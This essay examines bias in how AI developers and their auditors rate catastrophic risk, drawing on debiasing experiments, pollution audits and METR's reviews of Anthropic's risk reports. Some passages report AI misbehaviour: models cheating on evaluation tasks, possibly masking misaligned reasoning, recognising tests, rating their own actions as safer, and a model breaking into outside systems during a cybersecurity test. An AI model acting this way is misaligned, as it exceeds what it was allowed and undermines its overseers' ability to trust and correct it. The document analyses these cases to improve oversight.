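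Denis Newman-Griffis, one of the scientists quoted by the Science Media Centre, was sceptical of the industry's calls for restraint, saying that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". But OpenAI did more than talk when it cancelled a product a few weeks before its launch. If it had wanted only the publicity that a dangerous model attracts, it could have warned about the model's capabilities and sold it anyway.

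### Three dismissals and two accounts

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company's statement of 9 October, which appears in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), dates the dismissals to "last week". According to OpenAI, an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of the violations.

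The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers write in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job.

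Neither side claims that OpenAI punished anyone for a risk estimate, so the dispute isn't direct evidence about how the company rates risk. If the researchers are right, OpenAI removed people who were unusually willing to share evidence of danger, and their colleagues will have noticed, whereas if OpenAI is right, it enforced a confidentiality rule that most companies have.

The dismissals' effect on the remaining staff depends on which account the staff believe. The three researchers fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who shared that fear might give lower risk estimates than they privately believed, which would be strategic reporting rather than desirability bias.

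### A narrower prediction

These facts count against the idea that working in AI makes people think AI is safe. The idea that companies mainly use danger as advertising also fits the facts poorly, because it can't easily explain a cancelled product. Staff may still underestimate the risk from the particular model their company wants to release, especially when the evidence is unclear. Low risk ratings for current models alongside high risk estimates for future AI are consistent with this narrower bias, but also with unbiased judgment.

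Researchers could test this by asking staff at two companies to rate the risk of both companies' models from the same evidence. If everyone were worried about AI in general, all the ratings would be high, and if one model were more dangerous, both groups should rate it higher. Neither explanation would fit if each group put its own model's risk at 1% and the other company's at 2%. Even then, staff might not be influenced by what they hoped to gain from a release. They might know more about their own model than the shared evidence contained, or be defending colleagues they respect.

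## Methods for reducing the bias, and how well they work

Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to help. In an earlier version of their court-case experiment, Babcock and colleagues told participants about it, but this changed neither the gap between the two sides' predictions nor the number of settlements. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Methods that change how people reach a forecast have worked better, though researchers have rarely tested them on people with a large stake in the outcome.

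### Arguing against one's own conclusion

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared two ways of reducing bias. In one experiment people evaluated new evidence on a social issue, and in another they tested an impression of someone's personality. The researchers asked some of them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They led others to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did.

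People following the best-known form of the instruction ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. An AI evaluator could do this after a reassuring safety test, and should look for faults in the test if they would have looked for them after an alarming result.

The gain from considering the opposite can be modest. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested the method on anchoring, the pull of an initial figure on later judgments. Among participants who had seen a high initial figure, those who considered the opposite put the likelihood of using the supplier again at 68%, compared with 74% for those who did not. Considering the opposite also lowered their cost ratings by about a third of a standard deviation, but did not reliably change their service ratings. Because the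 study tested anchoring rather than the effect of wanting a particular outcome, the result is only a rough guide to desirability bias.

Babcock and colleagues ran their lawsuit negotiation with 49 pairs of business students and counted the results towards a course grade, which gave participants a more realistic stake. After the students had learned their roles and read the testimony, the researchers gave half the pairs an extra page. On it, they warned that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the ruling, and asked the students to list the weaknesses in theirs.

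The predictions of the judge's award differed by $4,676 on average within pairs who made the list, compared with $21,783 within the other pairs. Only 4% of the pairs who made the list failed to settle, against 35% of the others, and they incurred about half the legal costs. The gap in predictions was smaller by about 0.7 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a task that took ten minutes or less.

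Babcock and colleagues conclude that the exercise removed the bias, but their sample was too small to show that. The remaining gap could plausibly have been from zero to about $17,000. The extra page also told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and defendants that awards are often higher, so some students may simply have moved their predictions in the direction it suggested.

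Anthropic already has colleagues look for weaknesses in a draft risk report, but in the experiment the forecasters listed the weaknesses themselves. A developer could copy the experiment's method with little effort by having each evaluator write down the best reasons for thinking the model is dangerous before giving a rating.

### Imagining that the project has failed

A premortem is a meeting in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. Collins's *The premortem* describes a procedure devised by the psychologist Gary Klein. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly, and each member writes down possible reasons alone, including ones they would normally keep quiet out of politeness. The members then take turns reading out one reason, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded them all. Afterward, the manager revises the plan.

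The premortem is more popular than its evidence warrants. Klein cites a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington as showing that imagining an event as certain made people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. But Collins points out that these people produced about 30% more reasons, and that the researchers never checked whether the reasons were any good.

Later experiments found that premortems make people less confident. Veinott and colleagues (2010) studied 178 students and found that a premortem reduced confidence in an epidemic plan about twice as much as listing the plan's drawbacks did. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a large drop in confidence among 53 students evaluating a university's imaginary response to a security breach. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, which can't be checked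 for an imaginary plan because it has no outcome.

In 2016, Gallop and Bischoff tested how well teams identified risks, which is closer to a test of accuracy. They gave 101 experienced managers and engineers a plan for adding a new fuse to a torpedo, based on a real project. Teams that held a premortem found more risks than teams that brainstormed, counting only risks that an expert panel judged both creative and plausible. The premortem teams were also better at finding the unlikely but serious problems that the original project had missed. However, the participants were assessing a project that was not their own.

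*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Participants who imagined failure became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined success, but they tended to blame the failure on bad luck and other causes outside their control. They did no more than other participants to improve their results. A safety team that imagined a disaster might similarly blame a reckless customer and fail to improve its own monitoring.

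People use premortems on projects they care about. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from the Savannah River nuclear site and reported that they had greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks. But a team that identifies more risks doesn't necessarily make more accurate forecasts.

Government officials can find it risky to keep a written record of a premortem, and an AI company probably would too. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) held premortems on government strategy quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record, partly because a leak could have undermined support for the strategy. A developer's lawyers might be just as uneasy about a document in which staff describe how their model caused an imagined catastrophe. But without a record, nobody can check later whether the company ignored a danger its staff had described.

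### Changing the question, or paying for the answer

Asking forecasters how likely an outcome is, instead of what will happen, can reduce the bias and takes no extra work. In the obstacle race run by Park and colleagues, it cut the share of participants who favoured their own runner from 82% to 68%, where an unbiased group would have been near 50%. In the basketball game, it removed the bias. The researchers then repeated the race with 354 people, all assigned to the runner who was behind. Two thirds predicted that he would win, but only 41% to 44%, depending on the wording, judged him more likely to win.

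Professionals can give predictions that contradict their own probabilities. Park and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Milkov in which many petroleum experts predicted that an exploratory well would succeed even though they put its chance of success below 30%. An AI developer that asks its staff whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold may also get answers that contradict the staff's own probabilities. It could ask for a probability instead, and decide in advance how high the probability must be before it adds safeguards.

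Paying people for accuracy has produced conflicting results. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) asked Americans factual questions whose answers flattered one party, such as how the economy had done under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers shrank the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in the other. When the researchers also paid people for admitting they didn't know, the gap was about 80% smaller than without payment.

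Bullock and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose a Democrat thinks the answer that flatters Democrats has a probability *p* of being right. Let *I* be the payment for a correct answer and *c* the pleasure of cheering for the party, both measured relative to the value of answering honestly. The Democrat will give the flattering answer if *c* is at least (1 + *I*)(1 − 2*p*). With *p* = 0.3 and no payment, this threshold is 0.4. A payment of 1 raises it to 0.8, so fewer people cheer. But with *p* = 0.5 the threshold is zero whatever the payment, because someone with no idea of the truth loses nothing by cheering. Paying for "don't know" gives that person a reason to choose that answer instead.

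Payment worked much better for the political questions than for the football forecasts, where a $50 prize did not reliably make fans less optimistic. The political questions were about the past, and many people apparently knew the answer or knew that they didn't. Most of the fans seem to have believed their forecasts, as Simmons and Massey concluded, so the prize gave them no reason to give different ones. Payment should therefore reduce strategic reporting more than it reduces desirability bias. At an AI developer, it would also have to outweigh employees' incentive to protect the value of their shares.

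### Training, teams and feedback

Weather forecasters are the usual example of experts who learned to give accurate probabilities. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) attributes part of their skill to constant and unambiguous feedback, since a forecaster who dismisses the chance of rain soon learns whether it rained. The football fans also got frequent results, but nobody showed them their bias.

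Training can work faster when it gives people feedback on their own bias. Axt and To describe a session that first led people into confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, and then showed them how biased they had been. The training reduced the bias, and business students who took it did better afterwards on a case study designed to provoke the same error. Training doesn't always carry over to new problems. In another study, training in logic helped only when people learned both the abstract rule and worked examples.

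The largest test of forecasting training was a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies. Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned volunteers to receive probability training or none, and to work alone or in teams. The training taught them to start from similar past cases and to average several estimates. Training, teamwork, and grouping the first year's best forecasters into elite teams all improved accuracy. Over four years, training that took less than an hour improved accuracy scores by roughly 6% to 11%.

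The volunteers were forecasting elections, wars and treaties in other countries, and most had no stake in the results. Their errors came mainly from inexperience and overconfidence, so the gains aren't evidence that desirability bias fell. Teammates in the tournament could correct one another because they had different information and no common interest in the answer. Colleagues who all own shares in one company would tend to be wrong in the same direction, so teams might be a disadvantage inside an AI company. Google's forecasting markets did correct for optimism, but only because some employees made money by betting against it.

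### Starting from similar cases

Reference class forecasting starts from the results of past projects instead of the plan for the new one. The forecaster chooses a set of similar projects, looks up how they turned out, and places the new project within that range. This keeps the forecaster's hopes for the project out of the estimate, unless they start arguing that the project is an exception.

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues supplied much of the data. They found that costs in 258 transport projects exceeded estimates by an average of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. In 2003 the UK Treasury used similar figures to require government departments to add up to 44% to the estimated cost of ordinary civil engineering projects, up to 66% for unusual ones, and up to 200% for equipment and development projects. Departments could reduce the addition as they showed they had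 dealt with particular risks.

These planners had a lot at stake, so this is the most realistic evidence for any of the methods. But it comes from records, not from an experiment that randomly assigned projects to use the method or go without it. A correction based on past averages can also still be too small. In 2004 consultants applied Flyvbjerg's figures to a proposed Edinburgh tram line and raised the estimate from £320 million to about £400 million, which was meant to be enough four times out of five. The city opened a tram along much the same route in 2014, and it cost £776 million.

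An AI developer can start its forecasts from its record of smaller failures, since it has no set of past catastrophes to use. If outsiders had got around the safeguards of seven of its last ten models within three months, a forecast for the next model should start near 70%. Staff who think the new safeguards are better would then have to say how much better they are.

The choice of reference class can also be biased. NASA's managers set aside the failures of uncrewed rockets, and teachers' unions and school boards disagreed about which districts were comparable. A developer could reduce this bias by fixing the class before the tests begin, or by letting someone outside the company choose it.

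### Why disclosing a stake can backfire

Companies and professions often deal with a conflict of interest by disclosing it. An AI developer could disclose in a risk report, for example, that the report's writers own shares in the company. Readers would presumably trust the report less, but the disclosure can also change what the writers say.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people estimate the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jars more closely sent them suggestions. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20 if the estimator did not know about this incentive, and about $24 if the estimator did.

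People who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset their advisers' extra exaggeration. They were less accurate and earned less money than people who hadn't been told about the conflict, while their advisers earned more. The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected a discount. They may also have felt freer to mislead someone who had been fairly warned.

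These advisers had an obvious reason to exaggerate deliberately, so the experiment is better evidence about strategic reporting than about wishful thinking. But readers of an AI risk report would have the same trouble deciding how much to discount it, and they could not check it against a known answer afterwards. Disclosing a conflict of interest is more useful when readers can get a second estimate from someone without one.

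### Scoring a probability

Developers could discourage bias by scoring their forecasts with the Brier score or the logarithmic score, both of which are lower for better forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of an incident and the outcome, which is 1 if an incident happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

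Suppose an incident has a 10% chance of happening. The table compares an accurate forecaster, who says 10%, with an optimistic one, who says 1%.

| Score | Stated chance | If the incident happens | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.090 |
| Brier | 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.098 |
| Logarithmic | 10% | 2.30 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Logarithmic | 1% | 4.61 | 0.01 | 0.47 |

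The averages weight the two outcomes by their true chances, so the first average is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.090. On both scores, forecasters get the best average result by stating the probability they believe. But understating a 10% risk as 1% adds only 0.0081 to the average Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the two probabilities (0.09²). If a company docked an evaluator's bonus by $10,000 times the Brier score, this understatement would cost the evaluator $81 on average.

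The logarithmic score penalizes the same error more heavily, making the optimist's average score about 44% worse. It suits rare events better because it responds to ratios between probabilities. It also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong, which is harsh but would discourage anyone from calling a disaster impossible.

Neither the Brier score nor the logarithmic score can reliably reveal the bias from a handful of forecasts. Suppose two forecasters assess independent incidents that each have a 10% chance. The accurate forecaster gives each a 10% chance, and the optimist gives each 1%. Over ten forecasts, there is a 35% chance that no incident happens (0.9^10), and the optimist would then have the better score on both measures. Over 20 forecasts, two incidents would be typical. If only one happened, the optimist would still have the better Brier total (0.98 against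 1.00, where lower is better), but the accurate forecaster would have the better logarithmic total (4.30 against 4.80). Overall, the optimist would win 39% of 20-forecast contests on the Brier score and 12% on the logarithmic score.

Catastrophes are rarer still, so forecasts of them would take far longer to expose a bias.

### Forecasts that resolve within months

Because catastrophes are rare, a developer can test its forecasting on more common events that would precede a catastrophe or reveal the same weaknesses. Suppose its staff give each of 20 such events a 30% chance, and ten of them happen. If the forecasts were right and the events independent, ten or more would happen only about 5% of the time. If the true chance of each event were 50%, ten or more would happen 59% of the time. Twenty questions are enough to raise a serious suspicion of optimism, although several failures of one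 model may share a cause, which would make the evidence weaker than this calculation implies.

Suitable questions would have a date and a clear answer. For example, will someone publish a way around a named safeguard within 90 days of release? Will the model take a severely harmful action in more than a fifth of runs of a specified exercise? Will next quarter's search of test records find another break-in? Will the company have to correct this system card within six months?

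Staff should record their probabilities before they see any test results, and store the record where they can't change it. They would still know whose model they were assessing, but they could not adjust a forecast to fit a result they had already explained away. They could also write down in advance which results would count as alarming. Axt and To cite an experiment in which committing to hiring criteria beforehand eliminated gender bias, presumably because people could no longer adjust the criteria to suit the candidate they preferred.

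A developer could improve its forecasting score by looking less hard for break-ins or by choosing questions it was sure to get right, so someone else should choose the questions and decide the answers. Staff might also work harder to prevent an incident they had called likely. This would worsen their score but benefit the public, so a company should not punish every forecast that turns out too pessimistic.

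No AI developer appears to have published probabilities with deadlines for safety problems in its own models. None of Anthropic's eight misalignment ratings had a number or a deadline. The closest examples come from outsiders, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but its questions were about AI in general, and their deadlines of 2030 and 2050 are too distant for the results to correct anyone soon. The institute scored some of the AI questions from its 2022 tournament within a few years, which shows that the approach is practical.

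A good record of forecasting safeguard failures would not prove that a developer judges catastrophic risk well. Its staff might forecast these failures accurately because they see many of them, and still be too optimistic about a catastrophe that has never happened. A poor record would be more informative, because if a team underestimates common failures, there is little reason to trust its forecasts of catastrophic ones.

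### Asking the model to judge itself

Handing the judgment to the developer's own AI model may not remove the bias, because models are similarly lenient towards their own actions. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* tested 10 leading language models on 4,500 samples, including ethical dilemmas, factual questions and computer tasks. In one example, researchers forced models to click a phishing link, and the models then rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

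*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that a model was much less lenient when it judged the action in a fresh conversation, or when another model had taken the action. Separating the judge from the action therefore helps, much as it does with people. It would not remove every shared error, because a second copy of a model has had the same training. A separate monitor, for example, accepted Mythos 5's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation.

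The model's leniency may not come from anything like a wish, so it isn't evidence of desirability bias in machines. But the developer still gets a rating that leans towards calling the system safe. The developer could measure how far it leans by giving the model the same dated questions as the staff and scoring both sets of answers.

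## Auditors paid by the company they audit

An AI developer could also ask outsiders to judge its model. They would own no shares in the company and have no release date to meet, but they can still have a reason to favour the developer if it chooses and pays them. The forensic experts, for instance, scored offenders in favour of whichever side they thought had hired them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, knew of no audit market in which someone other than the audited company hired the auditor, so they created a market that worked that way.

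### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for the factories most likely to pollute. Each factory hired an audit firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report the readings to the state regulator. The safeguards on paper were that a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row and that the regulator could withdraw a firm's certificate for inaccurate reports.

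Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000. They infer that auditors often skipped some of the measurements and reported numbers for them anyway.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each factory an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least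 accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two systems at that point. The particles are soot and dust in boiler smoke.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
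| Repeat particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors' readings were within the limit than repeat readings, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of factories as over the particle limit, while the repeat readings showed 59% over it. The repeat readings also showed more very clean factories than the auditors did. Auditors who wrote down a number just under the limit without measuring anything would produce this pattern, because this would make dirty factories look cleaner and very clean ones look dirtier.

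The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often at factories under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come from attracting more honest firms.

The factories also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, partly because of a few extremely high readings in that group. When the researchers capped the extreme readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

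The regulator's penalties probably explain why. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when the reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases when the reading was over ten times the limit. More accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour only where a severe penalty was likely. An accurate assessment of an AI model might also change little if nobody had the power to act on it.

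### Sincere bias in professional auditors

An auditor who reports a measurement that nobody took knows the number is invented, so the Gujarat experiment is mostly evidence about strategic reporting. Few people would expect an AI evaluator to make up test results. Evaluators are more likely to favour a client without realising it.

Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman tested for this kind of bias in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. They gave 139 auditors from a large US accounting firm five cases that the accounting rules didn't clearly settle. In one, a sporting goods chain had sold one-year, three-year and lifetime memberships and counted all the fees as income for the current year. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those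 working for the investor 21%.

The difference is modest, with the odds of approval about 1.5 times as high, but it came from changing one detail in a hypothetical case. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

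Some of the auditors worked out the right accounting themselves before seeing the company's version, and others saw the company's version first. The order made no reliable difference. If outside reviewers of an AI risk report wrote down their own rating before reading the developer's, they could not copy the developer's rating, but they might still favour their client.

Two further experiments, each with 112 people recruited through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers, tested whether people believed their biased judgments. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an adviser to each. All four read the same information. The advisers gave their clients a public opinion, then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of the $14 million agreed on by a panel of eight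 professors.

In the first of these experiments, the sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Some advisers received a fixed fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some the chance of future business from the client. The form of payment had no significant effect on the private valuations, but 56 advisers were too few to rule out an effect. In the other experiment, every adviser received the same fixed fee, and the two sides were still about $5 million apart.

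The advisers knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. In the first experiment, the buyers' advisers guessed that their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman conclude that the advisers believed their biased valuations. The researchers acknowledge that advisers may also have repeated their public opinion in private to avoid contradicting themselves. If the bias is sincere, the threat of prosecution will do little to reduce it, because people can't correct a bias they don't know they have. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the process "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has compromised them.

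### When a rating agency changed who paid

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. In 1970, Moody's switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issue the bonds. Its rival Standard & Poor's made the same switch in July 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used the four-year gap to test whether the payer influences the rating. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, so changes in the economy could not explain any difference between them.

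While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this rise lowered the issuers' interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that gave it a greater conflict of interest, because they were likely to bring in higher fees or came from weaker borrowers.

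S&P's old ratings could have been too low, so its new ones weren't necessarily too high. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that companies share more private information with an agency they have a contract with. After the switch, agencies that charged issuers became better at predicting defaults relative to those that charged investors, so Bonsall reads the higher ratings as better informed. Weaker borrowers may have had the most to explain in private, which would fit this account. It is less clear why better information would favour bonds whose issuers paid higher fees.

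Two other studies cited by Duflo and colleagues point towards bias. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the more business-oriented ratings team. An AI developer might therefore gain something by separating its risk assessors from the staff who deal with customers, even if both groups work for the same company.

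Charging investors instead of the rated company may only change the direction of the bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings favoured the interests of the investors who were their clients. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably scrutinise the rating. An AI assessor who depended on donors alarmed about AI might similarly lean towards alarm.

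### Who chooses, who pays and who checks

Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes together because they had too few factories to test each one separately. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring auditors work, so occasional repeat measurements would be only a weak deterrent. If auditors were paid more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money or give some of it back to the factory.

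In the experiment, the pollution reported by auditors under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. The researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else that changed then could explain the rise. There is also tentative evidence that audit firms reported more accurately at factories under the old system after a college had repeated one of their readings. They may have realised that someone could check those factories too.

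The evidence on whether it matters who pays is mixed. S&P's ratings rose when issuers started paying, but advisers on a fixed fee still favoured their clients. A fixed fee removes the reward for a particular answer, but the adviser still works for a client. In Gujarat, the factories no longer chose or paid their auditors, so the auditors had no client in the usual sense. No study here isolates the effect of letting a company choose its auditor, although that choice probably gives the company the most power over the auditor.

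Companies buy credits called carbon offsets to fund emission cuts elsewhere, and the developers of offset projects hire and pay their own auditors. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), Coglianese and Giles examined 95 projects already known to have greatly overstated their climate benefits. Of the auditors approved by Verra, the largest offset registry, and still active in December 2024, 64% had validated at least one of these projects. Giles told Mongabay that auditors might unconsciously interpret evidence in their clients' favour (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025). Verra argues that who pays the auditors isn't the problem.

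The 64% figure is less damning than it sounds. If every auditor had validated 50 projects and one project in 50 was on the list, 64% of auditors would have validated at least one listed project by chance (1 − 0.98^50). The figure still suggests that the failures weren't confined to a few rogue firms. Verra, the registry, replied in *Beyond the Headlines* that "what matters is not who is paying the bill" but the systems that keep auditors independent and accountable. Gujarat's old scheme had such systems on paper, and they failed. The new scheme added checks that worked, but it also changed who chose and paid the auditors, so it can't show whether the checks alone would have been enough.

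Governments have adopted parts of the package. Gujarat's regulator began requiring random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and Harvard Gazette's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian State* adds that the auditors' work must be double-checked. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment but leave the fees to later guidelines. Another clause still mentions audits assigned by the company responsible for the project, so it is unclear whether companies will completely lose the choice of auditor.

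### Checking a risk that nobody can measure

The colleges in Gujarat could check the auditor's reading by measuring the same pollutant at the same outlet, but nobody can measure the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe. A regulator could ask two teams to rate the risk separately, but they might agree because they share a bias. Paying them for agreement would reward each team for guessing what the other will write.

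The tests behind a risk rating are easier to repeat. A second laboratory could rerun a random fifth of a developer's safety tests and compare the results, for example how often the model took a severely harmful action. That would expose invented or selectively reported results. Rerunning the tests would be less useful for detecting a lenient reading of an ambiguous transcript, which is closer to the accounting cases in which professional auditors favoured their clients.

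Repeat tests of an AI model could also mislead, because a model that recognises tests might behave well in both the original and the repeat, whoever ran them. The colleges' visits probably avoided this problem. Factories knew when their auditor was coming and could run their pollution filters that day, but the colleges came unannounced.

Random assignment needs a supply of qualified auditors, and 42 firms were active in the experiment's first year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an auditor of an AI developer presumably would. If Bonsall is right about the bond issuers, a developer might also share less with an assessor it hadn't chosen. A regulator would then have to require access as well as choose the assessor.

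Gujarat's legal limits also made the false reports easier to detect, because the readings clustered just below the limits. A rating such as "very low" has no numerical limit, so assessors could slightly bias their judgments of many models without leaving such a visible pattern.

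## Outside reviews of AI developers' safety claims

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about catastrophic risk four times since October 2025. Unlike Gujarat's old auditors, who were hired and paid by the factories they audited, METR takes no donations from AI companies. Each time, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low. But it thought one of Anthropic's arguments was too weak to support that conclusion, and in the latest review it suspected that the company's models had already crossed a warning threshold.

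| Review | Confidential evidence | Anthropic's control over publication | METR's main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, written answers, one employee interview | Checked the text, changed nothing | Tests could miss misaligned reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
| March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could veto the review; one minor point reworded | The model may recognise tests, and the limits of its abilities are unclear |
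| May 2026, automated research | Staff survey questions, internal review, monitoring results | Could veto the review; no redactions | The staff survey can't support a "very low" rating |
| November 2026, automated research | Full report, internal measurements, staff interviews | Could redact confidential material | The models may have crossed the early warning threshold by July |

### Asking the company to look again

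The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), took ten weeks. It describes a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. Several were about the reasoning that models like Claude write out before they act. Evaluators read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, so it matters whether training has rewarded the model for making its reasoning look harmless.

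Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer was too reassuring, but the staff who gave it may just not have checked.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, in case those answers were misleading. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR completed only one interview before its review ended. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview provides little reassurance. If one in five employees knew of a problem, a single random interview would miss it 80% of the time, while ten would miss it 11% of the time (0.8^10).

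An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had improved its report in response. The improved report gives readers a better account of the risk but less evidence of how well the company judges risk without help. In 2026 METR began publishing reviews of both the original and the revised reports, and it recommends reading the review of the original.

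The reviewers didn't use Anthropic's risk labels very precisely either. METR called the risk from Opus 4 "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed conclusions. Anthropic later treated these as different ratings. Even when two organisations agreed on a label, they might not have agreed on a number.

### The break-in that neither side knew about

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". However, METR had more doubts about the argument than it had the previous October. It was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks and Opus 4.5 in 5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

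METR wrote that there might be other misaligned behaviour that nobody had detected. In August, five months after METR had endorsed the rating, Anthropic's staff found records of such behaviour. According to Anthropic, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside organisations' systems during a cybersecurity test in January, after it was unable to abort its task.

METR had little chance of finding the break-in during its review. The confidential evidence it lists is the full report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and the company's answers to its questions. None of these could describe an incident that Anthropic didn't know about. Suppose a company's search has a 70% chance of finding such an incident. If a reviewer independently runs an equally good search, the chance that both miss it is 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If the reviewer only reads what the company found, the chance remains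 30%, however impartial the reviewer is.

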